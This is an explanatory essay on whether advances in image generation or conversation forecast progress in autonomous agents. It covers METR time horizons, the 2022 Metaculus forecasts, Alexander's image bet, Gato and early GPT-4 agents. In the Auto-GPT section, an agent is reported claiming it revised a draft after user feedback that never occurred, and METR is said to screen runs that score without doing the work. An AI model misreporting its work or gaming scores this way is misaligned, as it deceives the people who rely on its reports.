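# Does fast progress in image generation, conversation or other AI abilities predict progress in autonomous agents?

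## What it would mean for one ability to predict another

Over the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much better at many things, including making pictures, holding conversations, writing software and proving theorems. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, video or physical movement, though people often use the word more loosely to include abilities like conversation and mathematics. By contrast, agentic autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without human help, acting in an environment and correcting mistakes. An image generator turns one request into one picture, while a system that repairs a fault in a large program has to read files, guess the cause, change some code, run it and try again when the guess is wrong, perhaps hundreds of times.

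People often treat fast progress in image generation or conversation as a sign that capable autonomous agents are coming soon. A photorealistic picture or a suddenly fluent chatbot can make software that does a week of office work seem close. This inference has some basis. Many of the same companies build both kinds of system, with related methods and similar chips, so a breakthrough in one could well show up in the other.

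If picture quality or chat ratings predicted autonomy, forecasters would also save time and a lot of money, because autonomy is slow and expensive to measure directly. Anyone can judge a picture at a glance, but Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours, to build the best-known benchmark for autonomous work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Forecasters rely heavily on this one. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique, quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

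### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. They measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time skilled humans take, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

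METR starts from self-contained tasks that a program can score. Its 2025 paper used 170 such tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from a minute to about thirty hours. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, for example, takes about an hour. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

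To measure how long each task takes a human, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI gets. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person skews less than an ordinary average. For tasks with no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

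A bare language model cannot open a file, so METR next puts each model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of running estimates, each model gets six independent runs at every task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model earned the score without doing the work.

That leaves a success rate for every model on every task. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones:

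$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the time the task takes a human. Both $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half whatever $\beta$ is, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. A model with that slope and a one-hour horizon would have a 97% chance of success on a one-minute task, 80% on a twelve-minute task and about 14% on an eight-hour task.

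Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot, and the line's slope gives the doubling time, or how long the best horizon takes to double.

It is easy to read too much into a "two-hour horizon". GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are also based on how long a newcomer would take, such as a freelancer who has never seen the code. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it.

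METR measures tasks by how long they take people partly because models' success on hard questions had turned out to be a poor guide to whether they could complete practical tasks. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, says that models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, yet they still often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. If the people being timed already have the relevant expertise, their time reflects something closer to the number of actions a task requires. Rein thinks this may be closer to agency, though he calls that an open question.

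A model can solve all 97 tasks in the middle group by editing text through a command line, and most of them need no vision. Better image generation therefore cannot raise the score directly, and any connection must come from a common cause. Kwa and colleagues say that the tasks under a minute test professional knowledge and require no agency, so the horizon of a few seconds at the start of the series in 2019 hardly measures autonomy.

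### The software series and its error bars

In the 2025 paper, the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The tasks had also changed. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within months the best models were becoming too capable for that set as well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November figures use new, harder tasks, and most of the human times for those are estimates, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports. METR's own figure for the best public models is up to 27 hours. Faisal, following the news site The Information,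 loosely describes the result as tasks that take a person about a work week. The February 2026 figure in the table comes from a note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026).

| Published | Model | 50% time horizon | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | original 170 | Kwa and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 h 17 min | original 170 | METR |
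| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 4 h 50 min | original 170 | AXRP |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | enlarged set of 228 | METR |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours | new, harder tasks | Kinniment and colleagues |

The individual figures are uncertain. METR says its confidence intervals often span a factor of two in both directions, mainly because it has few tasks spread across a wide range of lengths. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The human times are also noisy. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and correcting for this noise might lower the newest horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

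The logistic curve used to estimate a model's time horizon can itself distort the result. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

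Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are much more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in late November for *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, propagating the uncertainty in human completion times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

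If the recorded human time for every task is twice the true time, every model's horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the horizon's doubling time stays the same. An error distorts the trend only if its proportional size changes with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data cannot rule this out. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so real growth would be faster than measured.

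A constant doubling time need not mean constant progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A comparison of how fast two abilities are growing thus depends on which part of the scale each was crossing.

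### Four meanings of "predicts"

The claim that progress in image generation predicts progress in autonomous agents could mean at least four different things, and people often use evidence for one of them to support another.

The claim that one ability predicts another might mean that models good at one are also good at the other. One could test this by scoring thirty models on both abilities and checking whether the rankings agree. The result would be useful to a company that has a model's score on one ability and wants to guess its score on the other. But because the comparison doesn't include dates, the company couldn't use it to predict when any model will reach a given level.

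Or they might mean that the two abilities grow at similar rates, such as both doubling every four months. A forecaster who finds matching rates may reasonably use one rate to fill a gap in the data for the other ability. But two abilities can grow at the same rate without being connected, so matching rates alone give no reason to expect an unexpected jump in one to come with a jump in the other.

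A third possibility is that one ability improves before the other. Most people have this in mind when an impressive AI-generated picture makes them worry about office jobs. It is also the easiest possibility to believe in mistakenly, because one of any two improving abilities will seem impressive first, if only because its test was easier. A lead is informative when the delay is stable, so that surges in the first ability are repeatedly followed by surges in the second after about the same interval.

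Nearly all AI scores have risen over the years. In the most demanding sense, one ability predicts another only if the two are still related after subtracting this shared trend, so that unusually fast progress in one goes with unusually fast progress in the other, either at the same time or later.

Two scores can be highly correlated even when changes in one don't help predict changes in the other. In an invented example, two scores start at zero and rise 5 points every half-year for five years. Each reading also includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. Over the eleven readings, the steady rise contributes a variance of 250 to each score and the noise contributes 9, so the expected correlation between the scores is about 250/259, or 0.97. But the correlation between their half-yearly changes is about 0, because each change is a constant 5 points plus independent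 noise, so a forecaster can't use an unusually large rise in one score to predict the change in the other.

The two abilities might instead have a real link, with half of the noise variance common to both scores, as it would be if some half-years were good for AI in general. The correlation between changes would then rise from 0 to 0.5, a large difference for forecasters, but the correlation between levels would rise only from 0.97 to 0.98. A researcher who looked only at levels could not tell whether the abilities were linked.

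Comparisons across models have the same problem. In a sample that runs from GPT-2 to the systems of 2026, models that are good at one thing will be good at nearly everything, because newer models are better all round. Comparing models released within a few months of each other removes most of that effect.

The stricter test, which compares changes, is also weak. Five years of half-yearly readings give only ten changes, and with ten pairs a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so a true correlation of 0.5 would usually be missed. Finding no correlation between changes is therefore mild evidence against a link, while a high correlation between levels is almost no evidence for one.

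### The forecast to beat

A forecaster can predict progress in autonomous agents by extending the trend in agents' own past performance. Progress in another ability, such as image generation, deserves weight to the extent that including it makes the forecast more accurate than this baseline.

Experienced forecasters work mainly from that series. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They did not, and he reassessed by comparing doubling times, which were about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons grew roughly threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when horizons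 were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

The baseline is good but could be better. At the start of 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. After one year of growth it would be 16 hours if it doubles every seven months, 33 hours if it doubles every 135 days and 50 hours if it grows tenfold. Chat ratings or image scores would have been useful in January 2026 if they had helped to choose among those three forecasts. Knowing only that image generation was improving too would not have helped, because all three forecasts are already based on AI continuing to improve.

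Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, made this kind of prediction on 14 January 2026, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later she thought this forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had been estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that took people more than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if it could still be measured.

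With six weeks of the year left, METR's figure had risen to 27 hours, but the tasks had changed since its February figure of 12 hours, so the two can't be compared directly. Doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours would have become about 75 by late November. An hour of human work on the new tasks may be harder for models than an hour on the old ones, or the 12-hour estimate may have been too high, since its uncertainty interval leaves room for a large overestimate. Taken at face value, 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess. The looser "work week" of the press reports, about 40 hours, would be at her 80th percentile. Her March guess concerned tasks like the old ones, so a result on the new ones cannot settle whether it was wrong.

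## Image generation and the forecasts it moved in 2022

In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, moved their date for the first general AI six years earlier within days. OpenAI had just unveiled DALL-E 2, which generates pictures from typed descriptions, and the timing made image generation look like a sign of much broader abilities to come. Leong (2022) gave the new date as 2036 on 12 April in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. Six days later, the blogger Scott Alexander gave it as 2033 in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022).

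The Metaculus question defined "general AI" narrowly, as a single system that could do a handful of impressive things, such as passing for human in conversation, scoring well on the SAT (an American college admissions test) and playing video games. Ryan Carey, commenting on Leong's post, pointed out that the question required only four tasks, which AI had almost solved already, and that a system able to do all four might still be far from automating all human work. Of the tasks Alexander mentions, only the games involve acting in an environment over many steps, so the forecast had little to do with autonomy.

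### What moved the date

Alexander linked the drop to DALL-E 2, Google's large language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper suggesting that developers could have trained better models with the same computing power. Since all three came out at about the same time, the drop doesn't show how much weight forecasters gave to DALL-E 2.

Some people inferred from that week's papers that autonomous agents might come soon. *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a post aimed at the effective altruism movement, said it might not take long "to create an agentic system capable of long-term decision-making". The post gave a probability above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Within days its author called the post rash and withdrew the call for an alarm, but stood by the probability.

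Alexander was unsure that the papers explained the drop. He didn't think they were more important than the first DALL-E or GPT-3, and he found it odd that one week's news should halve the remaining time when the previous decade had included four or five equally exciting developments. He worried that alarm spreading through an insular group might explain the drop. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, a forum where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had announced at the start of the month that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. The announcement contained little new information about timing.

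New forecasters may also have changed the average. Commenters on Leong's post noticed that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. Suppose Metaculus had taken a plain median and all 70 newcomers had given early dates. The median would then have moved to the 38th percentile of the original group's forecasts, even if nobody in that group had changed their forecast. That could explain part of the drop, but it's not obvious that it could explain six years of it.

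The drop is also less striking in a longer record. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) logs the date through the rest of the year, and Leong's commenters recalled its earlier values.

| When | Metaculus date for weakly general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | Leong (comments) |
| October 2021 | as late as 2047 | Leong (comments) |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
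| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |

The April drop only returned the forecast to its 2020 date, after it had moved fifteen years later and back again. A harder Metaculus question about general AI was just as volatile, going from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, although nothing in AI had gone backwards that summer. Metaculus users were also poor at predicting how far forecasts would move. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first...* (2020), a question about the arrival of general AI, they guessed that the site's best forecasters would be saying 2035 by that July, but the answer was 2030.

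Other forecasters gave very different dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a tournament held the same year, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) put advanced AI at 2060, while experts put it at 2046. Definitions differ, but the 14-year gap between those two groups is more than twice the April drop.

Given how far agents had come by 2026, the forecasters who moved their dates earlier were arguably right to do so. That doesn't show that progress in image generation was informative about agents. PaLM and Chinchilla were better reasons to move the dates, because the agents whose time horizons METR measures are language models in scaffolds.

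### Gato, which could play games but not draw

The further drop between April and June followed a paper about agents. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, a neural network built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. This single network could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

To train one network on such different data, Reed and colleagues converted all of it into tokens, the numbered units that language models work with. They split text into word fragments and images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and assigned each joint movement to one of 1,024 levels. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next token, but scored its predictions only on text and actions. Gato therefore took images as input but never learned to produce them, and its success did not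 depend on progress in image generation.

Gato affected the Metaculus date partly because of how the question was worded. One forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to combine conversation and video games in a single system. After Gato, the forecaster dropped that doubt and moved their date from 2034 to 2026.

Machine learning researchers disagreed about how impressive Gato was. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 control tasks, but the experts were mostly other AI systems, each trained by reinforcement learning on one task, and Gato had learned by imitating recordings of them. Critics said that it merely combined existing game-players in one file. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, whereas a version of the same network trained only on Atari did so on 44. Defenders replied that a network this small (1.2 billion parameters)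 was unlikely to gain much from mixing tasks, and that larger networks would gain more.

Reed and colleagues tested how different training data affected Gato's ability to learn new tasks. They kept four tasks out of the training data, trained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of the rest, and then gave each version a few demonstrations of the missing tasks. They trained one version only on text and images. This training helped it learn a three-dimensional foraging game, made no difference in learning to swing up and balance a pole, and made it worse at learning a simulated assembly task. In Atari boxing, a network with no prior training seemed to do best.

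The network has to interpret fairly natural-looking scenes in the foraging game, so practice at describing photographs may carry over. It receives no images in the pole and assembly tasks. The experiment was small, but it suggests that knowledge of images transfers to an agent only when the task requires vision. Most of METR's software tasks do not require it.

Later work has given the defenders more support, although in October 2022 *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on AI that controls real or simulated bodies, still judged that Gato was not fully benefiting from its shared design. In December 2024, *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) adapted a language model that already understood images to robot arms, navigation, games and computer interfaces. The resulting agent succeeded in 83% of attempts to find and pick up objects in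 simulated homes it had not seen, beating a policy that had access to the simulator's exact state. The paper also reports that learning from demonstrations alone rarely taught the agent to recover from its mistakes. The agent again benefited from the ability to understand images rather than to generate them.

### The bet on five prompts

DALL-E 2 made beautiful pictures that often didn't match their prompts. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. It lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to combine parts the way a description specifies. In June 2022 Alexander bet a commenter named Vitor $100 that image generators would manage this within three years. Vitor thought the problem required an actual internal model of the world and was perhaps as hard as AI as a whole, so the bet was partly about whether progress in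 image generation would be evidence of a deeper ability.

They agreed on five prompts, which asked for:

- a stained glass picture showing a woman in a library, where the raven on her shoulder holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a desert, with a child riding a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
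- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The best generator available on 1 June 2025 would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), Alexander declared victory. He gave Google's Imagen three out of five and Parti, also from Google, two, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none. Commenters objected, and Surge AI, which employs people to evaluate AI output, had ten of its workers grade Imagen's pictures. The cat was the only picture they clearly accepted. They split evenly on the llama, because some took the object near its tail for a globe. Nobody thought the last picture showed a farmer, and Alexander agreed to wait.

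Surge AI also had twenty workers compare Imagen with DALL-E 2 without telling them which was which. They favored Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. These ratings only rank the systems, so a picture can win even if it gets the prompt wrong, as most of the winning pictures did here.

Forecasters then overestimated how fast image generation itself would improve. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a 90% chance that one would. In January 2024, Edwin Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the better system had managed two prompts. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten pictures but still couldn't put a bell on a llama's tail.

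In June 2025, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o settled the bet by getting all five images right on the first try. Gwern Branwen, the writer both sides had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won, as Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

The table lists these scores alongside the time horizons of the best agents. The horizons marked "trend" are extrapolated backwards from 50 minutes in March 2025 using METR's seven-month doubling time, so they are only a rough guide.

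| Date | Image system | Prompts passed | Agents' 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | about 2 minutes (trend) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Surge AI) or 3 (Alexander) | about 2.5 minutes (trend) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | about 12 minutes (trend) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) or 4 (a LessWrong user) | about 37 minutes (trend) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | between 50 minutes and 2 h 17 min |

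The LessWrong score comes from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Both columns generally rise, and both seem to speed up around 2025, when agents' horizons were doubling faster. But this is one coincidence in a series of four changes, and the graders disagreed by up to two points out of five. The image score also reached its maximum of five out of five in June 2025, so it could not have been used to predict how far agents' horizons would rise in 2026, the change a forecaster would most have wanted to predict.

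Passing five prompts also falls short of mastering compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such systems, conceded the bet but disputed Alexander's interpretation of it. He noted that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data or led developers to fix those particular failures. He gave GPT-4o a new prompt that called for, among other things, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. It also misread its own pictures when he asked it to find the errors. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

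Image generators kept improving. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture made with ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle, with a police car in pursuit. The program had added an unprompted road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". A single picture that someone chose to share can't settle Marcus's prediction, but DALL-E 2 struggled with far simpler arrangements.

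Alexander found a prompt that GPT-4o also failed to draw correctly. He suspected that models would need better agency to draw very complicated pictures, so that they could draw one part, check the prompt and then draw the next. If he is right, progress in agents predicts progress in drawing very complicated pictures, which reverses the usual inference.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are all diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random static $\varepsilon$:

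$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1, where the picture is almost clean, to nearly 0, where only static remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the picture's caption, and estimates the static. Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared error of that estimate over a very large number of pictures.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static. The network estimates the noise in it, using the user's prompt in place of the caption, and the program removes a little of the estimated noise. The program repeats these steps, often a few dozen times. Early rounds settle the rough layout and later ones fill in the detail.

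Each step builds on the one before, a bit like an agent's steps, but the developer fixes the number of steps in advance and nothing outside the program reacts. The network never has to cope with a website that changes its layout halfway through or find out why a test failed. Each step repeats the task the network was trained on, with a noisy picture and a caption as input.

People also rarely mind small errors in a picture, such as an odd branch on a background tree, whereas one wrong character can stop a program from running. Even the bet, whose terms were strict about content, required only one good picture in ten. If a generator gets a prompt right 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten attempts. Someone then has to pick out the correct picture, but an autonomous agent must make that selection itself.

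Training data is another difference. The web has enormous numbers of captioned images, and two of the collections that Reed and colleagues used for Gato contain 1.8 billion and 312 million of them. For the real robot arm, they had about 15,700 recorded episodes. To teach the arm to stack a blue block on a green one, a person had to guide it through 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. Records of people pursuing long goals, including their mistakes and corrections, are much harder to find than captioned images.

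### The case for a common cause

Pictures and agents could still improve together if the same thing drives both. The best early evidence for this comes from Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. Working at OpenAI, they trained transformers of many sizes on images, video, images paired with text, and mathematics problems, and compared them with earlier results for language. The networks were nearly the same in every domain. Each learned to predict the next piece of the data, and its error, or loss $L$, followed one formula:

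$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used for training, and $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain no matter how large the model became, because the data are partly unpredictable. The second term is the error that more computing power can remove, and the exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly it shrinks as $C$ grows.

The best way to use more computing power was also similar across domains. The ideal model size grew roughly as $C^{0.7}$, where $C$ is computing power, so ten times the computing power called for a model about five times larger, whether the task was producing video or solving equations. The rates of improvement differed, as the fitted exponents show.

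| Domain | Exponent $\alpha$ for compute | Fall in removable loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 32% |
| Language | 0.048 | 10% (of the whole loss) |

Language isn't strictly comparable, since Henighan and colleagues couldn't estimate how much of its loss could be removed. But images at two resolutions improve at quite different rates, so a forecaster could not apply the rate from one domain to another.

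Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. In mathematics, the researchers tested models on problems harder than those in the training data. A model's performance on these problems depended almost entirely on how well it did on familiar ones, and size brought no further benefit. The researchers did not test any agents.

These results explain why so many fields seemed to progress at the same time. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited* (2022), Gwern argued more broadly that new results in vision, language and control continued a single, unbroken trend. Methods also spread between fields. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) introduced an image generator that predicts a picture at successively finer scales, with a design inspired by the way language models improve with size. Cheaper computing power or a better transformer should benefit both image generation and agents.

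But a forecast based on agents' own past progress already includes this common trend. Progress in image generation would add information only if a breakthrough in a shared method appeared there first, early enough to give a warning. Chinchilla, a result about training efficiency, is a better candidate for such a breakthrough than DALL-E 2, and forecasters learned of it directly rather than through image generation.

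### Does learning to make pictures improve understanding?

Progress in image generation would be more strongly linked to progress in agents if training a model to generate images also made it better at understanding or reasoning. Henighan and colleagues found some evidence that it helps with understanding. They took networks trained to generate small images and trained them further to name the object in a photograph, using ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. Larger generators became better classifiers, smoothly and predictably. This continued even where image generation barely improved with size, so the last small gains in generation may carry a good deal of information about what is in a picture.

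Recognizing what is in an image is very different from completing a day's work, however. Marcus found that GPT-4o couldn't reliably say what was wrong with a scene it had drawn, which suggests that even a single product can generate images without reliably understanding them. Training on images may not help an agent act, either, since on Gato's assembly task earlier training on text and images slowed the agent down. A direct test would be to take two otherwise identical language models, train only one to generate images, and compare their success on long tasks that need no vision. If the one trained on images did better, it would be hard to explain the difference by the common trend.

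### Companies that build one and not the other

A cruder way to compare progress in image generation and agents is by company. OpenAI and Google build leading systems of both kinds, and their prominence is probably one reason the two abilities seem related.

Anthropic is the most informative exception. Three of the four models in METR's series from March 2025 to February 2026 are versions of its Claude, and Anthropic offered no image generator during that period. Claude could take images as input, but it could draw only by writing code that a computer then rendered as graphics. Claude still reached a twelve-hour time horizon, so a developer did not need to sell an image generator to get there.

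By contrast, Midjourney's image generator was widely admired and good enough for Surge AI to test alongside DALL-E 3, but through early 2026 the company had no agent that competed with those of the large laboratories. Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, was in much the same position.

A handful of companies can't support a statistical conclusion, and companies choose what to build. Midjourney is far smaller than Anthropic and may never have tried to make an agent, so its record is weak evidence of what its methods could do. Anthropic's record is harder to dismiss, because the company had the money to build an image generator and became a leader in agents without offering one.

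## Conversation: chat ratings used to forecast agents

Chatbots have much more in common with agents than image generators do, because the same language model can power both a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot shows the model's answer to a person, who decides what to do next, whereas an agent's scaffold carries out the action the model proposes and then prompts the model for another. One can reasonably hope that a model that converses well will also make a good agent.

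### GPT-4 and the agents of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which conversed more fluently than any earlier model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it reached human level on most of the professional and academic exams OpenAI gave it. On a simulated US bar exam, it scored around the 90th percentile, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a later reanalysis that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people taking the July exam.

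Within weeks, programmers had built agents on top of it. The best known, Auto-GPT, had the model break a goal into tasks, carry them out one at a time and use each result to plan the next. Kahn (2023) described the excitement over a similar program in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Avram Piltch tried both programs for Tom's Hardware that April and found no practical job that either did well.

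In Piltch's most successful session, Auto-GPT spent 45 minutes and dozens of steps making a three-page website for an invented company. He had specified that the company collected no user data, but the site's privacy policy listed personal data the company might collect. When he asked for a Windows tutorial, Auto-GPT generated a plan to test its draft on a group of users, which it had no way to do. About ten seconds later, it generated a message saying it had improved the draft in response to their feedback. BabyAGI was supposed to write five tutorials, but it kept changing its list and restarting at number one.

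Piltch pointed out that these programs only chained together answers from the models behind ChatGPT. If a chatbot had given him a vague or invented answer, he would have written a better prompt. The agents had nobody to do that, so they kept building on their mistakes. But *On AutoGPT*, an early blog post, predicted large jumps as programmers improved the agents' memory, tools and monitoring, even if the models stayed the same.

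*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) soon measured how far behind the agents were. It tested them on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a store-management system. There were 812 tasks, such as finding out when a customer last bought shampoo, and programs checked whether the agent had achieved the goal. Computer science students completed 78% of a sample of these tasks, taking 110 seconds on average. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14%.

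GPT-3.5's best success rate on the web tasks had been about 9%. Exam percentiles and web-task success rates are different scales, so the two gains cannot be compared exactly. Still, agents improved less dramatically than exam results did.

Zhou and colleagues told the agents to stop if a task was impossible, and GPT-4 then gave up on 55% of the possible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.7% to 14.4%. GPT-4 was also inconsistent. Many tasks were variations on a template, and it completed every variation for only four of 61 templates. The researchers suspected that the models were poor at exploring and at recovering from failure, which exams don't test.

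*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap using 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious. One question was how many patients a particular clinical trial enrolled, according to a government website. People took 6 to 17 minutes per question, depending on difficulty, and got 92% right. The table compares people with the AI systems of the time, using test scores collected in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024).

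| System | GAIA score | Who chose the tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4% | no tools |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 5% | the program |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 15% | a person, for each question |
| Humans | 92% | themselves |

Running GPT-4 autonomously through Auto-GPT raised its score by one percentage point, while giving it tools that a person had picked raised it by eleven. The two setups also used different tools, so the human help may not explain the whole difference. Mialon and colleagues called Auto-GPT's results disappointing, although one of them worked for Auto-GPT.

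The prediction in *On AutoGPT* was largely right. *WebOperator* (2025) reports that two scaffolds using GPT-4 scored 15% and 35.5% on WebArena. Better software more than doubled the success rate, although the model was no better at conversation. Scaffolds do not always matter so much. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored about 50% on GAIA's public questions with each of two scaffolds. The best result in that evaluation was 65%, from Claude Opus 4.

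Fluent conversation came roughly two years before useful agents. A forecaster who expected in April 2023 that working agents would take a few years, rather than months, was about right. But this happened only once, so we can't tell from it whether the delay is stable.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

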